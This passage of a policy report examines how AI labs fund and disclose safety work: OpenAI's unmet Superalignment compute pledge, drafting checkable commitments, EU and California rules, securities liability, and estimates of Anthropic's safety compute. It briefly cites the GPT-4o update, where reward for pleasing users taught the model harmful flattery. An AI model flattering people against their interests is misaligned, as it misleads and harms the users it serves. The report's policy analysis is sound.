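Many social harms are spread so thinly that no single case forces a lab to act. If a new model raised the share of emotionally attached users from 0.15 to 0.18 percent, another 240,000 weekly users would be attached at ChatGPT's 2025 size, but managers would see only a small change in a number that is hard to measure.

There is also no agreed level at which such a change should stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, but labs have no shared threshold for emotional reliance. In 2025, OpenAI said it had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches.

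Commercial targets can override a team that has no power over the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A team that encourages people to take breaks works against such a goal.

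Outsiders may see the weakness in how a lab handles a poor result. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its main fix was to change the system prompt on claude.ai, and it left improvements in training to future models. That may be enough for Anthropic's own app, but other companies that build on the model don't automatically get the same prompt. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, and readers can check whether later models still need the workaround. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported mixed results and an improvement from the prompt.

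A lab can make cuts harder by setting its own limits before testing starts. One simple rule is that a new model may not do worse than the old one on any of these tests. The GPT-4o case shows why this rule isn't enough, since the earlier version was also too flattering. Clinicians should therefore help set a minimum score. Someone outside the product team should also have the authority to hold the release.

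### One budget or two

People who want one budget for social impact and catastrophic risk can point to the GPT-4o update. Training rewarded the model for pleasing people, and it learned to flatter them even when this harmed them. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of failure in more powerful systems, so work on flattery now may help with later dangers. A single budget also stops managers from dismissing present harms as a customer service matter. The proposal to spend one third of AI R&D budgets on safety takes this approach by including ethical use in that third.

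The argument for separate budgets is that the two kinds of work need different experts and evidence, and either can crowd out the other. Lawsuits and news reports push money towards harms that people can already see. But if managers compare everything with human extinction, a study of lonely teenagers will always look unimportant. Anthropic's policy proposals have one framework for catastrophic risks and another for economic effects, and would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

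Separate budgets are better because a combined total is too easy to inflate. A lab that gave $1 billion to medical charities and spent $50 million on testing dangerous capabilities could announce $1.05 billion for "safety and society". Separate budgets would show readers that $50 million went to testing. The release decision should still be joint, so that a model that passes its tests for biological weapons can't be released while the team studying vulnerable users has an unresolved objection.

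## Writing a resource commitment that outsiders can check

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It didn't name anyone to check the promise or set a date for reporting on it.

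Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never had close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI sets compute budgets every quarter, and researchers can ask for more chips between budgets. Managers routinely refused the team's requests, and one source said the shortage had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

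OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, but Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly to Leike, who had complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to improve as the stakes rose with each new model. They also described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Kahn's account of their reply includes no figure for compute.

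Kahn relied on about six anonymous sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized the company, though Altman said it had never done so. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began but agreed that the team got far less than 20 percent. This is fairly strong evidence, but OpenAI has not published the records that would settle the matter. The states now suing OpenAI allege that it broke the pledge, so the records may come out in court.

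### What 20 percent could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The South China Morning Post instead described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured for the next four years.

The difference is very large when a lab grows quickly. Suppose a lab starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total each year. The table shows how much compute the safety team would get under three readings of the promise, with the team's share of that year's total in brackets.

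| Year | Whole fleet | 20% of the starting stock each year | 5% of the starting stock each year | 20% of each year's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

The most generous reading gives the team 40 times as much compute as the least generous one. Even a fifth of the starting stock every year adds up to only 2 percent of the lab's total compute over the four years. Without a yearly minimum, the lab could also give the team nothing for three years and then all 80 units in the fourth, which would take 3 percent of that year's fleet.

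This makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. At the growth rate in the table, the fleet would have grown from 100 to about 250 units during the team's ten months, so The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent would be between 1 and 5 units. That is at most a quarter of what was promised if the promise meant 20 units a year, but the upper end is enough if it meant 5 units a year. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still make up the difference.

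Other words in the pledge are ambiguous too. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count work toward the pledge that did not involve Leike's team.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

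A better pledge would first need to state the total. A fixed number of chip-hours is easy to check. A percentage keeps up with the lab's growth, but checking it means verifying the size of the lab's whole fleet of chips as well as the part that safety teams use. Either can work if the lab states which it means and whether the total includes customers' use and chips on order.

The commitment needs a minimum for each quarter, because a four-year total lets managers put off providing the resources until they have left or changed their minds. Quarterly minimums also fit how OpenAI already budgets its compute.

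OpenAI's definition of the work was partly good. The company said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and reduce risks such as bias and misuse, so it could not fairly count those efforts toward the 20 percent. But it expected other teams' contributions to range from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", which could include a lot of ordinary model development. A strict definition would list dual-effect research separately and give examples of what counts.

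The commitment also needs an owner who can use the compute without asking permission again. Sutskever and Leike led the team, but managers could refuse their requests. OpenAI's vice president of research told them about the refusals, and the chief technology officer took part in the decisions. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win those arguments, and he stopped taking part in its work in November 2023. The lab should also name who takes over the commitment if it closes the team.

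If a commitment sets a reporting date, outsiders can treat a missing report as a warning that something is wrong. The checker should be someone outside the company with access to its records. Without a date or a checker, the public had to wait for employees to risk their shares by talking to a journalist.

Finally, the lab has to face a consequence if it falls short. It should later have to make up more hours than it withheld, because a lab whose fleet triples each year would find the same hours only a third as burdensome a year later. But a severe penalty, such as stopping all research over a small shortfall, would tempt managers to relabel other work as safety work.

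Here is OpenAI's pledge rewritten with these parts, assuming it means that the work gets a fifth of the starting stock throughout the four years. The starting stock used here, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in July 2023, is an invented figure.

"On July 5, 2023, we had 50,000 H100-equivalents in service, not counting chips on order. From October 2023 to September 2027, we will use at least 20 million H100-equivalent hours every quarter for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Work on the safety of current products doesn't count, nor does research that our capability teams also use. The head of alignment decides which projects get the hours, and only the board's safety committee can overrule the head's decisions. If we close the alignment team, the committee will name a new owner within two weeks. We will publish the hours used within 30 days of the end of each quarter.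 An outside auditor, whom the committee appoints, will check the published hours against our records and publish its opinion within 60 days after that. If we fall short, we will provide twice the missing hours in the next quarter, and we will not start a new pretraining run until we have done so."

A fifth of 50,000 chips could provide about 22 million chip-hours in a quarter, so the minimum of 20 million leaves some room for repairs and downtime. The public version also doesn't have to reveal how large the fleet has become since 2023, which a lab may want to keep from its rivals.

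Managers may object that nobody can plan research four years ahead, which is a good reason to include a way of changing the commitment. The lab could reserve the right to lower the minimum if it gives 90 days' notice and publishes its reasons, but it would still have to provide any hours it missed before the change. It would then have to explain a cut publicly before making it, whereas OpenAI's managers could refuse one request at a time without ever announcing that they had abandoned the pledge.

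### What the law and existing agreements require

Labs also have some obligations written by others. These contain little about the amount of resources, and several are voluntary or only proposed.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides on resources |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No set amount, but providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |
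| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | "Appropriate" resources for the people who manage risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No set amount, but a ban on some false statements |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |
| California's SB 27 | Proposed | A cap on R&D compute and possibly a minimum for safety |
| California's AB 1 | Proposed | Independent safety auditors inside labs |

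The European Union's rules come closest to a general duty to fund safety work. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began to apply on August 2, 2025. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but signing is the most straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

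A company that follows the Code assigns responsibility for risk at several levels, from the board to operational teams and, where it has them, internal and outside auditors. It also has to give these people the resources to do the job, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists as staff, money, information and computing power. Naming computing power is useful because a well-paid safety team without it would not meet the requirement.

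The weakness is the word "appropriate", which the Code doesn't attach a number to. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must set their risk criteria in advance, so they can't easily relax them just before a release. A lab could still argue that 1 percent of its compute is appropriate. A regulator could challenge that by asking for the lab's list of necessary safety work and checking whether 1 percent is enough to finish it.

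California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025).

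This ban is narrow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A false statement about protecting lonely teenagers would probably fall outside the ban. A false safety share might fall within it, because *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the state would have to show that the false figure was material (important enough to matter), and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

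A lab can remove much of this doubt by putting its resource commitment in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. These developers must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false statements about whether they do. If a lab commits to 20 million chip-hours a quarter in its framework, failing to provide them is itself a violation. The lab can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is tiny for a frontier lab, but a legal finding that it broke its own safety rules would hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

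Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. Unless those standards cover resources, a company could keep its promise with a three-person safety team and very little computing power.

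### California's bills of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, California's senator Josh Becker and attorney general Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Starting April 1, 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest labs may use for frontier AI R&D. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage. According to Lifland and colleagues, it would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such R&D in the previous 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps quarterly.

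The same companies would have to wait after last changing a model's weights before using it for frontier R&D. During the wait, they could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. This is a compulsory version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, although the bill leaves the length of the wait blank too.

The reports that SB 27 would require may be as useful as the cap to anyone checking a resource claim. Companies would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide compute, Lexie White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories as risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers. The emergency services office could also require a minimum share for risk mitigation, but only after it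 makes formal findings and considers less burdensome options. Lifland and colleagues say it would get this power in July 2027.

SB 27 would provide a public total, a regular reporting date and a penalty, all of which OpenAI's pledge lacked. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass, but they found serious gaps in it. The biggest gap for outsiders is that independent verification of the reports wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the labs either.

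Each lab could also choose how to count its computing operations. Suppose a lab uses half of its chips for R&D and half for customers, and the R&D chips run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed while the customer chips run at 20 percent. R&D takes 50 percent of the lab's compute if the lab counts the operations its chips could have performed, but 67 percent if it counts the operations they did perform. A lab facing a 55 percent cap on R&D could therefore comply by picking the first method. The state could prevent this by choosing one method for all labs.

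The bill's exemptions may matter even more. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a lab might be able to do R&D with smaller models outside the cap. Better training methods keep making small models more capable, and Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise this exemption. They also worry that startups could use a frontier lab's models for AI research without counting toward its cap, and that the results could then reach the lab.

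Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for R&D averaged about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would have added less than 2 percent to them. Legislators who want the fine to deter a large lab would have to rely mainly on the revenue percentage.

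AB 1, the ASSURE Act, addresses the shortage of outside checks more directly. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the bill would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists the Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors, who also sponsor SB 27. The two bills could work well together if legislators let AB 1's auditors check SB 27's compute reports from the start.

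Both bills could change a great deal or never become law. The legislature's main session begins on January 4, 2027, which leaves less than three months to pass SB 27 before its cap is supposed to start. Congress could also override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would set aside state laws on AI model development for three years. A lab planning its budget for early 2027 should prepare to report its compute use by category, because several of these measures move toward requiring this, but it can't yet know which cap it would have to meet.

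### Liability for false claims to investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States first files a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the registered shares can sue if the statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company lied. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated the claims with reasonable care.

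Another rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements outside the registration statement, including in interviews and on websites, if they are connected with buying or selling shares. It applies to private companies too. But under this rule, investors have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the false statement and that it caused their loss.

These laws work best for precise statements about the past. If a lab states in its prospectus that safety research used 10 percent of its R&D compute last year, but the true figure was 2 percent, the lab's records can prove the statement false. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support much of a legal claim.

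Promises fall somewhere in between. If OpenAI intended to provide the 20 percent in July 2023 and changed its mind that November, it broke its promise but didn't necessarily lie when making it. A commitment should therefore require regular reports of what the lab has already done. Each report is a new statement of fact, so a lab that has fallen short must either admit it or risk making a false claim.

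Warnings about the future are harder to judge. Anthropic's amended prospectus, quoted in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It would be difficult to prove this warning false just because the company didn't meet the threshold. However, US courts have sometimes found it misleading for a company to warn that something may happen when it knows it already has.

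Even a clearly false safety share may not lead to a successful lawsuit. The figure has to be material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. It might be material if customers choose the lab for its reputation for safety. But compensation under Section 11 depends on how far the stock has fallen, so investors recover nothing if the price doesn't fall, and some might be pleased to learn that the company spent less on safety than it claimed. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still take action, but people whom a model has harmed can't use these laws unless they also bought stock.

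State consumer protection laws can cover some claims that securities law does not, because they protect customers. To win on the compute pledge, the states suing OpenAI will probably have to deal with the same ambiguities about what the 20 percent meant that others have faced.

Securities law also does little to penalize silence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that leaving out information violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers false statements only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. A lab that publishes its safety share every quarter therefore takes on a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Compulsory reporting would remove that disadvantage, as long as every lab had to count its compute the same way.

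## Estimating a lab's spending from public evidence

A lab's own figure is the most direct public evidence of what it spends on safety, but outsiders can seldom check it. Company accounts are more reliable, since investors can sue over false ones, but the accounts don't have to separate safety from other research. Chip estimates, staff counts and lists of publications are weaker evidence, because an outsider has to guess how each relates to spending.

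### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20. The estimate was part of a proposal for tracking AI development, which also measures how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Wheatley, Anthropic explained its methods so that other labs could make the same measurements.

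The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. It also excludes salaries, grants to outside researchers and most of the cost of guarding the weights. If R&D used 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used about 4 percent of the total.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in the same week. Anthropic's models also do safety research, so the two shares may overlap, and adding them could count some compute twice.

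The estimate depends on how Anthropic sorted its computing jobs, and the public can't see the records. Because the safety share is small, a few disputed projects could change it a lot. If an outside judge moved 3 percent of R&D compute into or out of the safety category, the share would become 9 or 3 percent.

A reader also can't tell from a single week whether 6 percent is normal for Anthropic. Suppose safety teams use 6 units of compute every week and other R&D normally uses 94. If a large pretraining run raises other R&D to 194 units, the safety share falls from 6 to 3 percent, even though the safety teams use as much compute as before.

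No outsider has confirmed the figure, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organizations monitor measurements like this one. It expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together, so the 6 percent is a record of what it did in July, not a target.

Still, the figure deserves some trust. Six percent is not very impressive, and a company that wanted to look committed to safety could have chosen a broader definition or a different total to get a higher percentage. The figure is most useful as a starting point that later figures can confirm or correct.

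Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish much more, in a report every two weeks with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. An auditor would choose these at random, favoring projects that use more compute. If a tenth of the compute labeled non-capability actually went to capability research, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered such a project. Readers would still have to recognize it from the description, but mislabeling a large project would be risky for the lab.

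Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's AI unit requires figures that are shares of the same total and use a similar definition of safety. The New Yorker estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent, but that estimate covers one team that closed in 2024, while Anthropic's 6 percent covers all the work it counts as safety. The difference therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic spends several times as much on safety as OpenAI.

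### What company accounts add

Anthropic's S-1 gives outsiders a much better idea of the company's total spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which slightly more than half went to compute and infrastructure.

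The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion. This is a poor total to use in calculations about safety because about $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's rising value made these instruments more expensive on paper, and that the company's cash flow for the half year was positive.

These figures are preliminary. Anthropic warned on the cover of the October filing that its information "is not complete and may be changed". Auditors normally audit the annual figures in US filings like this but not the half-year ones, so the 2025 figures deserve a little more trust than the 2026 ones.

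US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense but not the purpose of the research. A safety researcher's salary can therefore go into the same line as a capability researcher's. Security costs are even harder to find because they may be spread over several lines, with engineers under R&D and guards under administration. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, its annual reports will have to describe how it manages the risks of cyberattacks and who oversees this, but not how much it spends on cybersecurity.

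Chip purchases don't show what the chips are used for either. In its S-1, quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. It could therefore double or halve the share of chips used for safety without signing a new contract.

The accounts do help to separate spending on paying customers from everything else. Gan calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73 percent went to something else. The 27 percent is the cost of serving customers, about $2.4 billion, divided by the total cost of compute and infrastructure, $8.945 billion. In 2025, at most 38 percent went to serving paying customers.

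The 73 percent includes free users and employees' everyday use of the models, so it isn't Anthropic's research share. It comes to about $6.5 billion, well below the $9.7 billion of R&D computing costs that Kahn reported for the same period. Kahn's figure is larger than the company's whole compute expense, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

The filing also provides a check on an earlier outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that R&D made up 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Gan's minimum of 62 percent for the same year also includes spending on free users, so the two figures are compatible. This is encouraging for estimates of how a lab divides compute between research and customers, but the filing can't be used to check estimates of the division between safety and capability.

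Such an estimate quickly goes out of date, as later figures show. Sacra, a research company that serves investors, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. Revenue was 2.08 times this expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic blamed the lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

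Those higher prices also make dollars a less reliable measure of chip-hours. If capability teams used the expensive short-term chips while safety teams stayed on cheaper long-term contracts, safety's share of the dollars would be smaller than its share of the chip-hours, though the opposite could also happen. An outsider who applies the 6 percent to a dollar total has to assume that both kinds of team pay about the same price per chip-hour.

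The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so the payments give a rough idea of the size of OpenAI's computing bill, but they don't show what OpenAI used the chips for.

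Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their prospectuses are public. According to its prospectus, Z.ai spent about 1.6 billion yuan on R&D in the first half of 2025, roughly 70 percent of it on computing services. An outsider can therefore separate compute from salaries within Z.ai's R&D, which is harder for most labs. But the spending is categorized by what Z.ai bought, so chips rented for a safety test and chips rented for a capability experiment appear on the same line.

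The accounts that cover Google DeepMind and the AI units of Meta and SpaceX also cover large businesses outside frontier AI. Google's data centers, for example, also run its search engine and serve its cloud customers. An outsider therefore has to estimate the lab's share of the company's spending before estimating how much the lab spends on safety.

### Estimating compute from outside

Data centers are hard to hide, and their electricity supply limits how many chips they can run. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a data center with a gigawatt of power can run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the estimate also depends on which chips the lab installed.

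Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI separately estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would put the world total between 11 and 17 million. Because both estimates come from the same group, they don't independently confirm each other.

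Outside estimates are becoming more important because labs are disclosing less. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that developers no longer publish the training code, model size, amount of data or training time for several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can still estimate how much compute went into training.

An estimate of a lab's total compute can expose an impossible claim about how much goes to safety. If a lab with 1.7 million H100-equivalents announced that it used 500,000 of them, or 29 percent, for safety, analysts could ask whether enough chips remained for its customers and its known training runs. A false claim of 5 percent would be much harder to catch, because 85,000 chips are less than the likely error in the estimate of the total.

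### Jobs, departures and publications

Job advertisements show what a lab wants to do next. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was looking for someone in Tokyo to coordinate sites, energy and financing for several gigawatts of computing capacity. This is good evidence that Anthropic wants to expand in Japan, but not that it has the chips. Advertisements for safety researchers have the same weakness. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a lab may leave it online for months.

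Staff counts are closer to actual spending, but outsiders usually have to assemble them from professional profiles and author lists. Job titles often don't show what people work on. A "research engineer" might build misuse classifiers or speed up pretraining. A safety team can also grow while its share of the company's staff shrinks.

Departures get more attention, partly because people who leave can speak more freely. In August 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company's staff working on the safety of future, much more capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is a serious loss of experience. But departures are more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of spending, because the number alone doesn't show whether OpenAI hired replacements in other teams or how much compute the remaining staff had.

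Publications are the easiest evidence to count. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

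The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are too weak for that conclusion. A reader replying to the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Finke agreed to include it in a new version. Missing that blog could cause a large error because the post counts are small. If Anthropic's main blog had 20 posts in a year and 6 were about safety, adding 10 safety posts from the other blog would raise the safety share from 30 to 53 percent.

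Any count of publications also tends to overstate safety's share of a lab's work, because labs can publish much of their safety work but publish very little of the research that improves their frontier models. Suppose a lab publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 10 of its 90 capability projects. Safety then makes up 44 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects.

Google DeepMind's share is also distorted in the opposite direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models. This makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. Finke also reports that safety researchers he knows there find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If so, a low count could mean that the lab does little safety research or that it publishes little of what it does.

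Finke acknowledged these limits and described the count as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the real question. Publication counts can show which topics a lab works on, or that a safety program has stopped publishing. They can't be converted into a share of compute, because a paper that needed a month on 10,000 chips counts the same as an essay that needed none.

### Outside indexes

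The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies on a much wider range of evidence. Its December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Independent experts read the evidence and assigned the grades.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
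| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The grades help identify companies with no serious safety policy. No company got more than a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. But the experts mostly judged public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a lab with a modest safety budget and thorough documents may get a better grade than one that spends more and publishes less. The grades also predate Anthropic's compute figures and most of the events of 2026.

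Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose. It has 100 indicators, worth one point each, on subjects such as training data, compute and the effects of models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM got 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Some of the fall reflects new indicators and newly added companies rather than less disclosure by existing ones.

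Companies disclosed especially little about training data and training compute. A higher transparency score makes a lab's spending easier to estimate, but it doesn't mean the lab spends more. A lab that reported a safety share of 1 percent would deserve credit on this index for disclosing it, but would still deserve criticism for spending so little.

### A worked estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough to support a rough estimate of what its safety compute cost in the first half of 2026. The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

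safety compute = total compute spending × R&D share × safety share of R&D

Multiplying $8.945 billion by 73 percent and then by 6 percent gives $392 million. Both percentages are uncertain, and the formula leaves out two other problems. The table adds one source of doubt at a time. Its ranges are judgments about what is plausible, except that Gan's calculation limits the first one.

| What the estimate allows for | Lowest | Highest |
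|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the published figures | $392 million | $392 million |
| R&D took 55 to 75 percent of compute spending | $295 million | $403 million |
| Safety averaged 4 to 8 percent of R&D over the half year | $197 million | $537 million |
| Safety's chip-hours cost 20 percent less or more than average | $157 million | $644 million |
| A different definition removes a third of the work or adds half as much again | $105 million | $966 million |

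The R&D share could be well below 73 percent if free users and employees' everyday use took a lot of compute. It could also be slightly higher, since paying customers used at most 27 percent. The second range is wide because Anthropic measured only one week, which fell after the half year ended on June 30.

The definition can move the estimate in either direction, depending on whether it counts dual-effect research and misuse classifiers.

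The final range is ninefold, but its ends require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some of them will probably cancel out. A standard way to allow for this is to express each error as a factor, *f*, and combine the factors through their logarithms:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²))

On the low side, the four factors are 1.33, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.5, which combine to about 2. On the high side, they are 1.03, 1.33, 1.2 and 1.5, which combine to about 1.7. The more likely range is therefore about $200 million to $670 million, or 2 to 7 percent of Anthropic's compute spending.

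Although the range is wide, its upper end, $966 million, is less than 11 percent of the compute spending. Unless these assumptions are badly wrong, Anthropic was well below the 25 percent minimum for safety that ptd and Lifland and colleagues have proposed. But the estimate can't show whether Anthropic's safety share rose or fell during the half year, or whether it was higher than OpenAI's.

Doubling the estimate also wouldn't give a reliable figure for the whole year, because compute spending rose. At the same shares, Anthropic's safety compute would have cost about $430 million in the third quarter alone, though some of the increase would reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

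More disclosure would narrow the range, though no single figure would narrow it much. If Anthropic published the safety share for every week of the half year, the likely range would shrink to about $230 million to $610 million. An agreed definition alone would reduce it to between $230 million and $550 million. With both, the range would be $270 million to $470 million, and most of the remaining doubt would be about how much compute went to R&D and what the chip-hours used for safety cost.

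## Auditing a resource claim with access to the lab

An auditor who can read a lab's records can count much of what they would otherwise have to guess. The job records show how much compute went to R&D, which projects the lab counted as safety work, and how the split changed from week to week.

The AI Futures Project's plan for checking such records is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Dean and Larsen published the details quickly, in November 2026, because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

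### From job logs to a published figure

The lab starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry shows the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Dean and Larsen also want the log to include details specific to each kind of job.

| Kind of job | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| R&D | The code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn |
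| Serving customers | The model, the amount of text, whether the text feeds into training, and the conversation itself unless the customer has zero data retention |
| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any R&D jobs that the model launched |
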